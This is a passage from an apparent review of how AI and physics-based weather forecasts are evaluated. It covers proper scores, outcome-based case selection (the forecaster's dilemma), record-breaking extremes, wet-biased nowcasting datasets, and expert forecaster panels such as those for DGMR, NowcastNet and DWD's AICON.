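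Training with a proper score also calibrates the ensemble to the training data. A large network fits the past better than it will predict the future, so it learns a spread that is too narrow for new weather. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, had this problem with FGN's latest successor. Their remedy is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. During training, all members of an ensemble share the same switched-off parts, so the resulting variation doesn't add to the spread between them. In real forecasts, each member gets its own pattern and the ensemble widens. This only partly solved the problem, because the new model's forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and size were still narrower than its predecessor's, which Rasp and colleagues attribute to possible overfitting.

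### Record heat

Average scores give little information about performance on rare events, and several studies had found that learned models did worse than physics-based ones on extremes. Most of those studies tested single forecasts from models trained to minimise squared error, which inherently blurs extremes. In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues repeated the comparison with ensembles in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. They tested GenCast and FGN against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that grid cell, month and hour.

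They also included a statistically corrected version of the ECMWF ensemble, which is closer to what weather services issue. The Brier scores in the table are for forecasts three days ahead, and the share of missed records varies with lead time.

| | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records observed ÷ records forecast | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | baseline | 1.48 | 39–45% |
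| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| FGN | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

In the middle column, 1 is ideal. The raw ECMWF ensemble predicted records only about two thirds as often as they happened. FGN's probabilities for records were almost exactly right, although some researchers had suspected that CRPS training makes models overconfident.

The last column isn't a proper score, and ranking the systems by it could mislead. The corrected ECMWF ensemble missed the fewest records, but partly because it forecast them about 40% too often. On missed records, it is level with FGN or slightly ahead. The Brier score also penalizes false alarms, and on that score the ensemble is well behind FGN.

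A proper score doesn't help if the record of what happened is wrong, and the two records used here often disagreed. The main results score the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, on which both learned models had trained. That analysis contained 795,818 record-breaking cases in 2022, and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the same forecasts against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Half a day later in the forecast, when most of the land was in daylight, the learned models again scored better.

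They also checked 5,778 weather stations. FGN's advantage on records was 10% three days ahead and 19% half a day later, and GenCast's was 7% and 16%. The learned ensembles missed 50–52% of station records entirely, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. These results are probably the best guide to the size of the gain, since neither learned model had trained directly on the stations. The advantage is real but smaller than the headline figures. The study also covers only one year and one variable, and Alet and colleagues had used 2022 as the validation year while developing FGN, which may have slightly improved its results.

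For rain, too, the measured improvement depends on which observations are treated as the truth. Rasp and colleagues report that WeatherNext 3 reduced the CRPS of early rain forecasts by up to 60% when scored against a satellite product, 30% against American radar and 10% against rain gauges. The satellite product was one of the model's training targets. The gains were largest around the line between rain and no rain, and the evaluation stopped at 4 mm in six hours, so it did not test forecasts of downpours.

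### Turning single forecasts into probabilities

Many models still issue a single forecast, and comparing them by RMSE favours those trained on squared error. Brenowitz and colleagues addressed this by grouping forecasts from different start times into an ensemble and scoring it with the CRPS. Gneiting and colleagues propose a method that needs no extra forecasts. They take each model's past forecasts at a location and use the observed outcomes to convert each forecast into a probability distribution. They choose the distributions that give the lowest possible average CRPS, provided that a higher forecast never leads to a lower distribution. They call this average the potential CRPS.

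The potential CRPS depends only on the order of the forecasts, so doubling every forecast, or shrinking them all towards the average, leaves it unchanged. In a simulation, Gneiting and colleagues gave four forecasters identical knowledge of the weather and had each report a different number: the underlying weather state, the mean, the median and the 90th percentile. Their RMSEs ranged from 7.58 for the mean, which theory predicts will do best, to 12.46, but all four had a potential CRPS of 3.52.

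The five-cell shower gives the same result. Squared error favoured the blurred map over the sharp guess and the dry map. None of the three contains any information about which cell will get the rain, so over many showers the method converts all three into a 20% chance of rain in every cell. Each then has a potential CRPS of 8.0, so blurring no longer improves the score.

On real forecasts for 2020, GraphCast had a better potential CRPS than ECMWF's main physics-based forecast for surface pressure, temperature and wind, up to ten days ahead. So its lead doesn't come only from blur. Pangu-Weather scored better than the physics-based forecast on pressure and wind but worse on temperature. The potential CRPS of ECMWF's single forecast also nearly matched the actual CRPS of its operational ensemble, though as an estimate of ensemble performance it was slightly too optimistic one day ahead and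 too pessimistic after a week.

A drawback of the potential CRPS is that it does not penalize miscalibration. A model that forecast exactly half the true rainfall every day would get a perfect score of zero, because the fitted conversion would double each forecast. Someone using the model's own output would prepare for 25 mm of rain when 50 mm was going to fall.

This matters a great deal for extremes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based forecast with three learned models on record-breaking weather in 2022. The models' forecasts were about equally informative about extremes and differed mainly in calibration. The physics-based model forecast heat records 1.52 times as often as they occurred, and the learned model Aurora only 0.38 times as often. A version of the potential CRPS that concentrates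 on records corrects both errors before scoring the forecasts, so it leaves out most of the difference between the models.

Correcting forecasts before scoring them is reasonable because weather services also correct raw forecasts before publishing them, so an error that past data can repair does users little harm. This defence works well for everyday temperatures, where a service has years of cases to learn from. It is weaker for records, because past cases are few and the potential CRPS corrects forecasts using the same outcomes it then scores them against. The potential CRPS also works on one location at a time. Gneiting and colleagues state that it does not test whether a forecast is physically consistent across places and times, so it could not distinguish a coherent shower from five unrelated cells.

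## How does the choice of test cases change the winner?

Even a proper score can rank an exaggerated forecast above an honest one if the evaluator scores only the days when an extreme event occurred. A proper score gives a forecaster no reason to misreport when every case is scored, but evaluators often select cases by what happened. They do this because events such as heavy rain and record heat matter a great deal yet are too rare to affect a yearly average much.

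### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that the public usually judges forecasts only after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press credited the economists who had predicted it with superior skill. Someone who predicts a crisis every year would get the same credit on that evidence. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter after a trial over the lack of warning before the L'Aquila earthquake, though the supreme court later acquitted them. This kind of scrutiny makes constant predictions of calamity look better than honest forecasts.

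Suppose the chance of rain is 20% every day, and an evaluator keeps all the wet days but only one dry day in ten. Out of 100 days, that leaves 20 wet and 8 dry. It rained on 20 of the 28 remaining days, or 71%, so the best-scoring forecast is now 71%. The table gives the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Forecast every day | All days | Selected days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the true chance) | 0.16 | 0.47 |
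| 71% | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.29 |

On the selected days, even a forecaster who is certain of rain every day beats the honest one.

The general rule takes two lines to derive. Let $x$ be what the forecaster knows, $p(y|x)$ the true probability of outcome $y$, and $w(y)$ the chance that the evaluator keeps a case with that outcome. If the forecaster reports $f$ and the score is $S$, the expected contribution of the case is

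$$\int w(y)\,p(y|x)\,S(f,y)\,dy = Z(x)\int p^*(y|x)\,S(f,y)\,dy, \qquad p^*(y|x)=\frac{w(y)\,p(y|x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$, the overall chance of keeping the case, makes $p^*$ add up to 1. The forecaster can't change $Z(x)$. The remaining integral is the expected score of someone who believes $p^*$, and a proper score is best when the report matches the belief. So the best report is $p^*$, which is proportional to $w(y)\,p(y|x)$. In the example, rain gets 1 × 0.2 and no rain gets 0.1 × 0.8, which gives 0.2/0.28 = 71%. Lerch and colleagues credit the result to a 2011 paper by Gneiting and Ranjan.

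If the evaluator selects test cases by something known in advance, such as the season or the latest radar map, $w$ is the same for every outcome and cancels, so the honest report is still best.

The same thing happens with forecasts of a quantity. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes that average zero, with a third of their variance predictable. One forecaster makes perfect use of the predictable part. Another always issues the long-term distribution. An "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of the first forecaster's forecasts.

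| Forecast | MSE, all cases | MSE, highest 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-term distribution | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on the highest outcomes. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67, because most of what made the outcome high was unpredictable. Anyone looking only at high outcomes would conclude that the perfect forecast was biased low. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same effect in retail, where a shop runs out of strawberries by midday and its managers then ask whether the forecast had predicted the rush.

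The effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made most of the variance predictable, the perfect forecast also won on the extreme cases. Testing only on extremes is therefore more likely to mislead for forecasts of individual showers, or of weather a week ahead, than for forecasts of tomorrow's temperature.

Evaluators can still emphasise extremes without selecting cases. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. An evaluator interested in heavy rain can instead use the threshold-weighted CRPS, which adds up only the scores for thresholds above, say, 10 mm. It is still proper, and it includes every day, so a forecast of 30 mm on a day that stays dry counts against the forecaster. In the simulation, the extremist again came last, at 0.575, but the perfect forecast (0.018) scored barely better than the long-term distribution (0.019).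 Lerch and colleagues also found that statistical tests using weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the right forecast than tests using ordinary scores.

### Who forecasts records best?

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared learned models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They defined records much as Wessel and colleagues did, but for cold and wind as well as heat. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land.

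Over all cases, the learned models mostly had a lower RMSE than HRES. On record-breaking cases alone, HRES beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost every lead time, and the same was true in 2018. In a press release from KIT (2026), the Karlsruhe institute where Zhang works, one of the researchers says that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

In October, Biegert and colleagues (including Zhang) tried several scores on the same forecasts of record heat, cold and wind in 2022. When they scored only the observed records, HRES generally had the lowest error, as in the earlier study. They then used a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms. At longer lead times, HRES did considerably worse on this measure than all three learned models, and Aurora generally did best.

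The models make different kinds of mistake. The false alarm ratio in the table is the share of forecast records that didn't happen.

| | Model | Records missed | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
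| | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

For every 100 observed heat records, HRES correctly forecasts 53 and raises 99 false alarms, while Aurora correctly forecasts 27 and raises 11. Scoring only the observed records ignores the false alarms, which are HRES's main weakness. The two models have similar CSI scores, 0.27 for HRES and 0.24 for Aurora. HRES forecasts 26 more records but also raises 88 more false alarms. Used as they are, its forecasts therefore suit someone for whom a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, which may well be true of a hospital preparing for a heatwave.

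The threshold-weighted squared error itself favours cautious forecasts. Suppose the record is 40 °C. A forecast of 38 °C gets a penalty of 4 if the temperature reaches 42 °C, while a forecast of 42 °C gets a penalty of 12 if the temperature reaches only 38 °C, although both are wrong by 4 °C. If those are the only two possible temperatures, forecasting 42 °C scores better than forecasting 38 °C only when the chance of a record is above 75%.

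Like ordinary squared error, this score favours the conditional mean, which usually lies below the record even when a record is quite likely. Pangu-Weather missed 82% of heat records, 94% of cold records and 96% of wind records, yet at longer lead times it often beat HRES on this score. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that the score puts extra weight on false alarms and probably gives an advantage to models trained on squared error.

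No model consistently won in 2022 on the version of the potential CRPS that concentrates on records. So the choice of score accounts for much of the disagreement about records, but probably not all of it.

The five-cell shower suggests that there is more to HRES's success on observed records than the common explanation, which is that HRES shows a realistic possible outcome while the learned models show a blurred average. If an evaluator scores only the cell where the 10 mm/h shower fell, the blurred forecast of 2 mm/h has a squared error of 64. The sharp guess has an error of zero one time in five and 100 otherwise, which averages 80, so the blurred forecast still wins, as it did over all five cells. Scoring only that cell instead favours a forecast of 10 mm/h in all five cells, which has an error of zero.

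Selecting test cases this way rewards over-forecasting, and HRES over-forecast heat records by about half. But it forecast cold and wind records about as often as they occurred and still had the lowest error on them. Perhaps the learned models are weaker on these records, as Zhang and colleagues argue. HRES may also have benefited because Biegert and colleagues scored all the forecasts against ECMWF's own analysis, which is closely tied to HRES.

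Zhang and colleagues ran two checks for the forecaster's dilemma. In the first, they selected cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, broke the record, and HRES still did better. This avoids selecting by outcome, but models that forecast records on different days are then tested on different cases. In the second, stronger check, they varied the temperature or wind speed at which a forecast counted as predicting a record, so a lower threshold could compensate for forecasts that were too mild. When the models caught the same share of records, HRES raised fewer false alarms than any of the learned models.

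However, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for the same year, 2020. Measured by the potential CRPS for extremes, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, including at record thresholds. The study used a coarse 1.5° grid, which may smooth out local peaks. Its main results also score HRES against ERA5 instead of HRES's own analysis, but the paper reports broadly consistent results when ECMWF's analysis is used, so the choice of observations alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

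Case selection also can't explain why an earlier study by Olivetti and Messori found a slight advantage for learned models on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind. That study too scored only the observed extremes. Records are much rarer than the top 5%, so selecting them may penalise mild forecasts more, but the same pattern would appear if learned models really struggled with unprecedented weather.

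Zhang and colleagues' main evidence for such a difficulty is that the learned models' errors grow almost linearly with the margin by which a record is broken, as if the forecasts had a soft cap. Even a perfect forecast would show some of this growth. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecast falls short of the outcome by two thirds of the outcome's value on average, or 1.33 when the outcome is 2 and 2.0 when it is 3. The growth in error is therefore weak evidence of a cap. The comparison with HRES is stronger evidence, because HRES's errors on the same kinds of record grew much less, and hardly at all for cold records.

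The evidence so far is against Zhang and colleagues' expectation that learned ensembles would also have similar trouble with unprecedented events. The learned ensembles that Wessel and colleagues tested gave better probabilities for record heat than the physics-based one. On observed records only, the mean of each learned ensemble also had a smaller error, 1.4–2.9 K compared with 2.8–4.1 K. Selecting cases by outcome is no more valid here, but this comparison at least uses the ensemble mean for every system. Statistical correction brought the physics-based mean to about the same level as the learned ones. *Beyond the record* (2026) extends the comparison to variables other than heat and reports that learned ensembles did better on most of the variables and lead times it examined, even for events that exceeded local records.

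### Training and testing on rainy days

Nowcasting researchers routinely select cases by outcome. Like Ravuri and colleagues, they build datasets with extra rain, then train and test models on them. In *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of training on such data from the effect of testing on it. They trained the same model design twice and tested both versions on two sets of cases.

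The diffusion model takes German satellite images and generates radar maps for the same moment and for 15 and 30 minutes later. The rain-rich sets use the sampling method from DGMR, which keeps a completely dry sequence with a probability of 0.4% and raises that probability with the amount of rain, up to 100%. This left about 426,000 training examples from 6.2 million candidates. The uniform training set is a random sample of the same size. The two test sets, one rain-rich and one uniform, each have 122,644 sequences from 2020.

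An ideal model trained on the rain-rich set would learn $p^*$, given by the formula for the forecaster's dilemma, instead of the true probabilities. In the earlier example, it would forecast a 71% chance of rain when the true chance is 20%. If its developers selected the test cases in the same way, 71% would be the best-scoring forecast and the model would look perfectly calibrated, so the test would not reveal the problem.

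The table shows results for 20-member ensemble forecasts. Radar reflectivity is in dBZ, a logarithmic scale on which 10 dBZ is about 0.1 mm/h of rain and 30 dBZ about 2.6 mm/h. The rank bias shows where the observation falls among the sorted ensemble members, from −1 if it is always below all of them to +1 if it is always above. A negative value means the ensemble's forecasts are too high.

| | Rain-rich training, uniform test | Rain-rich training, rain-rich test | Uniform training, uniform test | Uniform training, rain-rich test |
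|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency bias, 10 dBZ | 1.54 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0.59 |
| Frequency bias, 30 dBZ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| CSI, 10 dBZ | 0.198 | 0.363 | 0.171 | 0.299 |
| Rank bias | −0.065 | +0.260 | −0.045 | +0.295 |

The model trained on rain-rich data forecast light rain 54% too often when tested on ordinary weather. When tested on rain-rich cases, it appeared to forecast light rain 31% too rarely, and its CSI nearly doubled. A developer who saw only the rain-rich results would try to add rain to a model that already forecast too much light rain. The model trained on uniform data showed the same reversal, so the test cases must be causing it. The reversal also appeared when Metzl and colleagues ran the model trained on rain-rich data over Italy.

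In the example with a 20% chance of rain, suppose 20% of the ensemble's members have rain, matching the true chance. Over all days, the frequency bias is 1 and the members' average CSI is 0.11. Dropping nine in ten of the dry days removes most of the false alarms but none of the hits or misses. The frequency bias therefore falls to 0.28 and the CSI rises to 0.19, though the forecasts are the same.

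Training on rain-rich data had a smaller effect than the theory predicts for an ideal model. It did make the model forecast more rain, and switching to uniform data removed 30% of the excess light rain. But the model trained on rain-rich data still looked far too dry on the rain-rich test set, where an ideal model would have looked calibrated. It had a better CSI and threshold-weighted CRPS on both test sets than the model trained on uniform data, and it came closer to the right frequency of moderate and heavy rain. Training on extra rain therefore seems reasonable, as long as developers test on ordinary weather.

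Evaluators can estimate a model's scores on a uniform test from a rain-rich test set if they know each case's chance of selection. They divide each case's weight by that chance, so a dry day kept with a probability of one in ten counts as ten dry days. For the model trained on rain-rich data, this gave a frequency bias of 1.540, compared with 1.541 on the uniform test, and the same CSI of 0.198. The method fails if some cases had no chance of selection. According to Metzl and colleagues, this rules it out for SEVIR, a widely used benchmark of storm images.

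The choice of test cases matters most when developers use the scores to adjust a model. Metzl and colleagues varied the guidance strength, a setting that exaggerates the satellite images' influence on the generated map. A strength of 1 leaves the model unchanged.

| Guidance strength | Uniform: bias at 10 dBZ | Uniform: bias at 38 dBZ | Uniform: weighted CRPS | Rain-rich: bias at 10 dBZ | Rain-rich: CSI at 10 dBZ | Rain-rich: weighted CRPS |
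|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.363 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 2.14 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.439 | 3.52 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 6.47 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.495 | 3.45 |

On the rain-rich test, most scores are best at a guidance strength of 4. On ordinary weather, that setting forecasts the heaviest category, about 10 mm/h and above, more than six times as often as it occurs. The threshold-weighted CRPS also favours the wrong setting on the rain-rich test. It is a proper score, but selecting cases by outcome removes the guarantee that the true probabilities score best on average. CSI for light rain rose with guidance on the uniform test too, from 0.198 to 0.249, so a developer who looked only at CSI would have been misled even with better test cases.

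Metzl and colleagues trained each version of one type of model only once, on German weather from May to October. The scores hardly changed over the 30 minutes, so the task is closer to estimating current rain from satellite images than to forecasting future rain. The effect of the test cases follows from arithmetic and should appear elsewhere, but the effect of the training data could be larger or smaller for other models.

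### The cases behind DGMR's results

Metzl and colleagues point out that DGMR's two calibration diagrams show opposite biases. The reliability diagram, which compares forecast probabilities with observed frequencies, indicates that DGMR predicts too much rain. The rank histogram, which counts how often the observation falls at each rank among the ensemble members, indicates that it predicts too little. Ravuri and colleagues had reweighted the reliability diagram to represent ordinary weather, but they state that their method for the rank histogram couldn't use the weights, so the histogram represents the rain-rich test set.

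Case selection would produce this pattern, but that doesn't prove it was the cause. The two diagrams measure different things, and nobody has repeated the rank histogram on uniform cases. Of the two, the reweighted diagram is the better guide to how DGMR would behave in daily use, and it suggests that forecasters should treat DGMR's rain probabilities as somewhat too high.

The Met Office panel also judged selected cases, all with medium or heavy rain, so the forecasters never saw a method predict a downpour on an afternoon that stayed dry. The study didn't test how this selection affected the 89% figure, so any conclusion about that is an inference.

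The selection probably helped DGMR, which keeps heavy rain in its maps, against the axial attention model, whose map of most likely values tends to leave it out. Leaving out heavy rain is usually correct on an ordinary day but nearly always a mistake on days chosen for their heavy rain, so the panel would have seen few cases where the omission was right.

The effect seems to have been modest. Much of each map would have had little or no heavy rain even during these events, so the forecasters could see false alarms within a map. They also complained that PySTEPS produced too much intense rain, which they would not have done if they simply preferred the forecast with the most rain. Selection therefore seems unlikely to explain DGMR's lead over PySTEPS, though it may have widened DGMR's lead over the axial attention model.

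A second panel could settle the question by choosing its cases from the radar map at the start of each forecast. Some showers on those maps would grow into heavy rain and others would die out, so the forecasters would judge each method on both.

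## Is expert judgement a better standard than the score?

Forecasters' judgements of weather models conflicted with the scores long before there were learned models. Around 2000, weather centres began running physics-based models on much finer grids. Mass and colleagues (2002) and Kain and colleagues (2003) found that these forecasts looked better to forecasters, but their point-by-point scores didn't improve to match. Finer detail incurred the double penalty whenever it was slightly out of place. Nobody had trained these models to lower a score, so the problem was in the scoring.

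This history supports the forecasters, but it doesn't make their preferences a reliable standard. The Met Office panel was a single exercise with several weaknesses, and few other panels have published numbers.

### A second nowcasting panel

The closest follow-up, from China, is *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2023), which tested a model that forecasts rain up to three hours ahead. One of the model's networks predicts how rain areas move, grow and fade at scales of about 20 km. Another, trained with a discriminator as DGMR is, adds detail down to 1–2 km.

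The China Meteorological Administration (CMA) publicly invited senior meteorologists to take part in the evaluation, and 62 volunteers from the central observatory and 23 provincial ones completed it. Each ranked forecasts for 15 events, drawn at random from a pool of 2021 events in the United States or China with a lot of rain above 20 mm/h. They watched the forecasts on a website as animations, in random order and without model names, and could pause them at any point. The forecasts came from NowcastNet, PySTEPS, a learned model called PredRNN that the CMA already used, and a version of DGMR that the researchers had trained.

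The forecasters made some rankings after seeing the later radar observations and others after seeing only the radar maps from before the forecast. The table shows how often they ranked NowcastNet first, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Outcome shown | Outcome hidden |
|---|---|---|
| American events | 75.8% (72.1–79.3%) | 71.9% (66.6–76.8%) |
| Chinese events | 67.2% (63.1–71.1%) | 64.4% (58.9–69.7%) |

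The paper's headline figure of 71% is close to the average of the two results with the outcome shown.

DGMR had taken 89% of first places at the Met Office, but here it can't have taken more than about 36% in any of the four comparisons. The drop doesn't mean the Met Office forecasters were wrong, because a share of first places depends on which rival models are included, and this panel also judged forecasts twice as far ahead. A model's CSI on a fixed set of cases, by contrast, stays the same when a new model appears.

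The scores matched the forecasters' judgement. Zhang, Long and colleagues used the power spectrum and neighbourhood CSI, a version of CSI that tolerates small errors in position. They report that NowcastNet was more accurate than its rivals for rain above 16 mm/h and that the variation in its forecasts was closer to that of real radar maps throughout the three hours. They show these results as curves, without a table of values.

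However, DGMR's developers had also used both measures to tune the model. They required each candidate setting to have a power spectrum at least as good as that of PySTEPS, then chose the setting with the best average neighbourhood CSI at 16, 32 and 64 mm/h. Choosing by CSI alone would have misled them, but they checked for blur first with the spectrum, and forecasters liked the resulting model. This is modest evidence that two scores together can guide development where one would mislead. The evidence would be stronger if forecasters had also ranked the settings that the spectrum test rejected.

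The forecasters preferred NowcastNet more often on American events than on Chinese ones, by 8.6 percentage points when they could see the outcome. Zhang, Long and colleagues acknowledge that judging American weather may have introduced some bias but expect it to be minor. Forecasters may be stricter about weather they know well, or NowcastNet's Chinese forecasts may have been worse because it trained on only 19 months of Chinese radar data, compared with five years of American data.

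### Does hindsight change the ranking?

The rankings with the outcome hidden are closer to a forecaster's real work. Hiding the outcome lowered NowcastNet's share by 3.9 points for American events and 2.8 points for Chinese ones. Judging by the widths of the confidence intervals, each difference is uncertain by six or seven points either way, so the true effect of hindsight could be zero or as much as about ten points.

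This seems to answer the objection that panels only reward forecasts in hindsight. But without the outcome, forecasters could judge only whether a forecast was plausible, for example whether the showers kept moving in the same direction and grew or faded as real showers do. If they chose the same model almost as often with the outcome as without it, they may have been ranking mostly by plausibility in both cases. A panel that does this could reward a model for predicting realistic storms in the wrong places.

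It is also possible that NowcastNet really was the best model in about 70% of the events and that experienced forecasters could often tell in advance. The percentages fit either explanation. A better test would have each forecaster rank the forecasts for the same event before and after seeing the outcome. This would reveal switches that the overall percentages can hide. If 20 out of 100 rankings switched away from NowcastNet and 24 switched to it, its share would rise by only four points. If most switches were towards the more accurate forecast, it would be clear that forecasters were using the outcome.

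### Daily use at the German weather service

The German weather service, DWD, tried a slower kind of evaluation. Its learned model, AICON, kept the most small-scale energy in the WP-MIP comparison, but its error grew faster than that of other learned models. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) explain in *AICON* how this came about.

The developers began with the usual method of training on longer forecasts. They further trained a coarse version of AICON, with a 52 km grid, on 24-hour forecasts made of eight three-hour steps. In June 2025 this version had a lower RMSE than ICON, DWD's physics-based model, for most variables above the surface in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. But the extra training had also removed some of the variation at scales below 1,000 km.

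DWD therefore trained the final version, with a 13 km grid, only on single three-hour steps. Its RMSE is lower than ICON's on most surface variables for the first few days, but higher on surface pressure after about two days and on the height of pressure surfaces. DWD chose finer detail even though it had evidence that training on multiple steps could produce better headline scores.

AICON began running around the clock in September 2025. Forecasters compared it almost daily with ICON and other models, and it entered full operational use in March 2026. According to Göcke and colleagues, their evaluation "validates the particular training strategy", including the decision not to train on longer forecasts.

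The forecasters' evaluation supports using AICON, but it can't show that the choice not to train on longer forecasts made the model better. The forecasters found AICON useful and about as good as ICON for rain, temperature, wind and pressure. However, the paper gives no ratings and doesn't mention any comparison between AICON and a version trained on longer forecasts.

The forecasters' comments are still informative. Forecasters noticed that AICON's maps were smoother than ICON's, which the power spectra confirm, and that AICON tended to underpredict strong winds. They also found that it handled rain along fronts better than showers and sometimes exaggerated the effect of mountains on rain. A single score averaged over many stations would probably not show either rain pattern.

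But they mostly looked at the first three days of the forecast over Germany and central Europe. Beyond about 72 hours, AICON produces unrealistically heavy rain at isolated grid points, always the same ones and mainly along coasts. Göcke and colleagues show this fault by comparing seven-day forecasts around the Mediterranean with satellite estimates of rain. Such a comparison can cover every coast and lead time, including those that forecasters in Germany have little reason to check.

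AICON's forecasts are also steadier than ICON's. Göcke and colleagues measured this with an index that adds up every change between successive forecasts for the same moment that moves away from the value that eventually verified. They note that forecasters may trust a steadier model more. Steadiness helps people plan, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. A model that always forecast the long-term average would get a perfect index of zero, because its forecast for a given day would never change. Blurring can also make forecasts steadier, so forecasters who treat steadiness as a sign of skill may favour blurred forecasts.

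### Testbeds and blind ratings

Forecasters and researchers meet each spring at NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, to rate experimental forecasts of severe storms. In 2025, they evaluated forecasts from five learned models about seven days ahead (NOAA, 2025). According to NASA GMAO's *GEOS-2km During the 2025 NOAA-HWT Spring Forecast Experiment* (2025), a NASA physics-based model with a 2 km grid was rated highest that year for forecasts two to three days ahead.

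The vendor of StormNet, a commercial learned model, claims that it ranked first in 2026. In OpenSnow's *StormNet ranks first outperforming Google and other models*, the vendor says that hundreds of expert forecasters supplied the ratings and that StormNet won on every day from the third to the seventh. Both this announcement and NASA's come from the winning model's own developers. Developers are more likely to publicise a first place than a fourth, so such announcements aren't a fair sample of the ratings.

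Some of the testbed's earlier findings have independent support. *Storm based verification and intercomparison of forecasts* (2026) checked forecasts from several physics-based models that participants had judged in 2023. It treated each storm as an object and compared the forecasts on the storms' structure and the conditions around them. The results were consistent with the participants' judgements, so a numerical score can match forecasters' judgements if it measures the features they look at.

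McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues plan to use forecasters' judgement to develop such scores. Operational meteorologists will rate WP-MIP's rain forecasts without knowing which model produced them, and researchers will use the ratings to design measures of how useful forecasts seem to the people who work with them. The researchers have not yet reported any ratings. The plan makes sense because the archive already holds 42 sets of forecasts, too many for a panel to keep re-rating, and a score can be recalculated whenever it is needed. But a score fitted to the ratings could also pick up the forecasters' biases. If realistic detail impresses forecasters too easily, models trained on the new score will produce more of it.

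### How reliable are the judges?

If forecasters often disagree about the same forecasts, a panel's result depends on who happened to take part. Most panels have each forecaster rank different events to cover more weather, so they can't measure this disagreement. But all 56 forecasters in the study by Ravuri and colleagues ranked the same three extra cases, which allows a rough estimate.

In the Scottish case, 93% of forecasters put DGMR first, so two picked at random would have made the same first choice about 86% of the time. In the other two cases, 73% put DGMR first, and two forecasters would have agreed 56–60% of the time, depending on how the other votes split. If forecasters had chosen at random, they would have agreed 33% of the time. The cases were chosen to be difficult, so forecasters may agree more often on ordinary ones.

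Disagreement also makes a figure such as NowcastNet's 71% harder to interpret. It could mean that NowcastNet gave the best forecast in 71% of storms and any competent forecaster would agree. Or it could mean that 71% of forecasters prefer its style in every storm and the other 29% never do. In the first case, a weather service would want to know which storms are the exceptions. In the second, it might let each forecaster choose a model.

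Panels can also judge far fewer cases than a score can. Sixty-two forecasters ranking 15 events each produce 930 rankings, whereas Zhang, Long and colleagues also computed scores on 288,000 American radar sequences sampled from ordinary weather. At five minutes per sequence, ranking them all would take one forecaster 24,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. Nor could a panel judge the output at each of the 500,000 training steps for NowcastNet's detail-generating network alone. Even at the end of development, the panel's margin of error of about four percentage points could easily hide a small improvement between two versions.

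Forecasters' experience may mislead them when the technology changes. In a physics-based model, fine detail comes from equations that also govern the rest of the forecast. A generative model can learn to produce similar detail because it looks real, so the detail is a weaker sign that the rest of the forecast is right. None of these panels measured how much forecasters adjust for this.

Weather services keep scores partly because personal impressions of skill are unreliable, as the forecasters in Australia's Northern Territory discovered when they saw their results. The US National Hurricane Center's annual review shows how easily one season can give the wrong impression. The review, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), compares the Center's 2025 forecasts with those from the previous five years and with a simple statistical baseline that uses past storms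 and the current storm's recent behaviour.

| Atlantic wind forecasts, three days ahead | 2020–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average official error | 10.9 knots | 15.8 knots |
| Average baseline error | 19.2 knots | 31.6 knots |
| Improvement over baseline | 43% | 50% |

The official forecasts improved relative to the difficulty of the season's storms, even though their error rose by 45%. The season had three Category 5 hurricanes and many storms that strengthened rapidly, and the baseline's error rose by 65%. Anyone who remembered the season's misses might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the forecasts had got worse, and the raw error alone would have given the same impression.

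### Hurricane tracks

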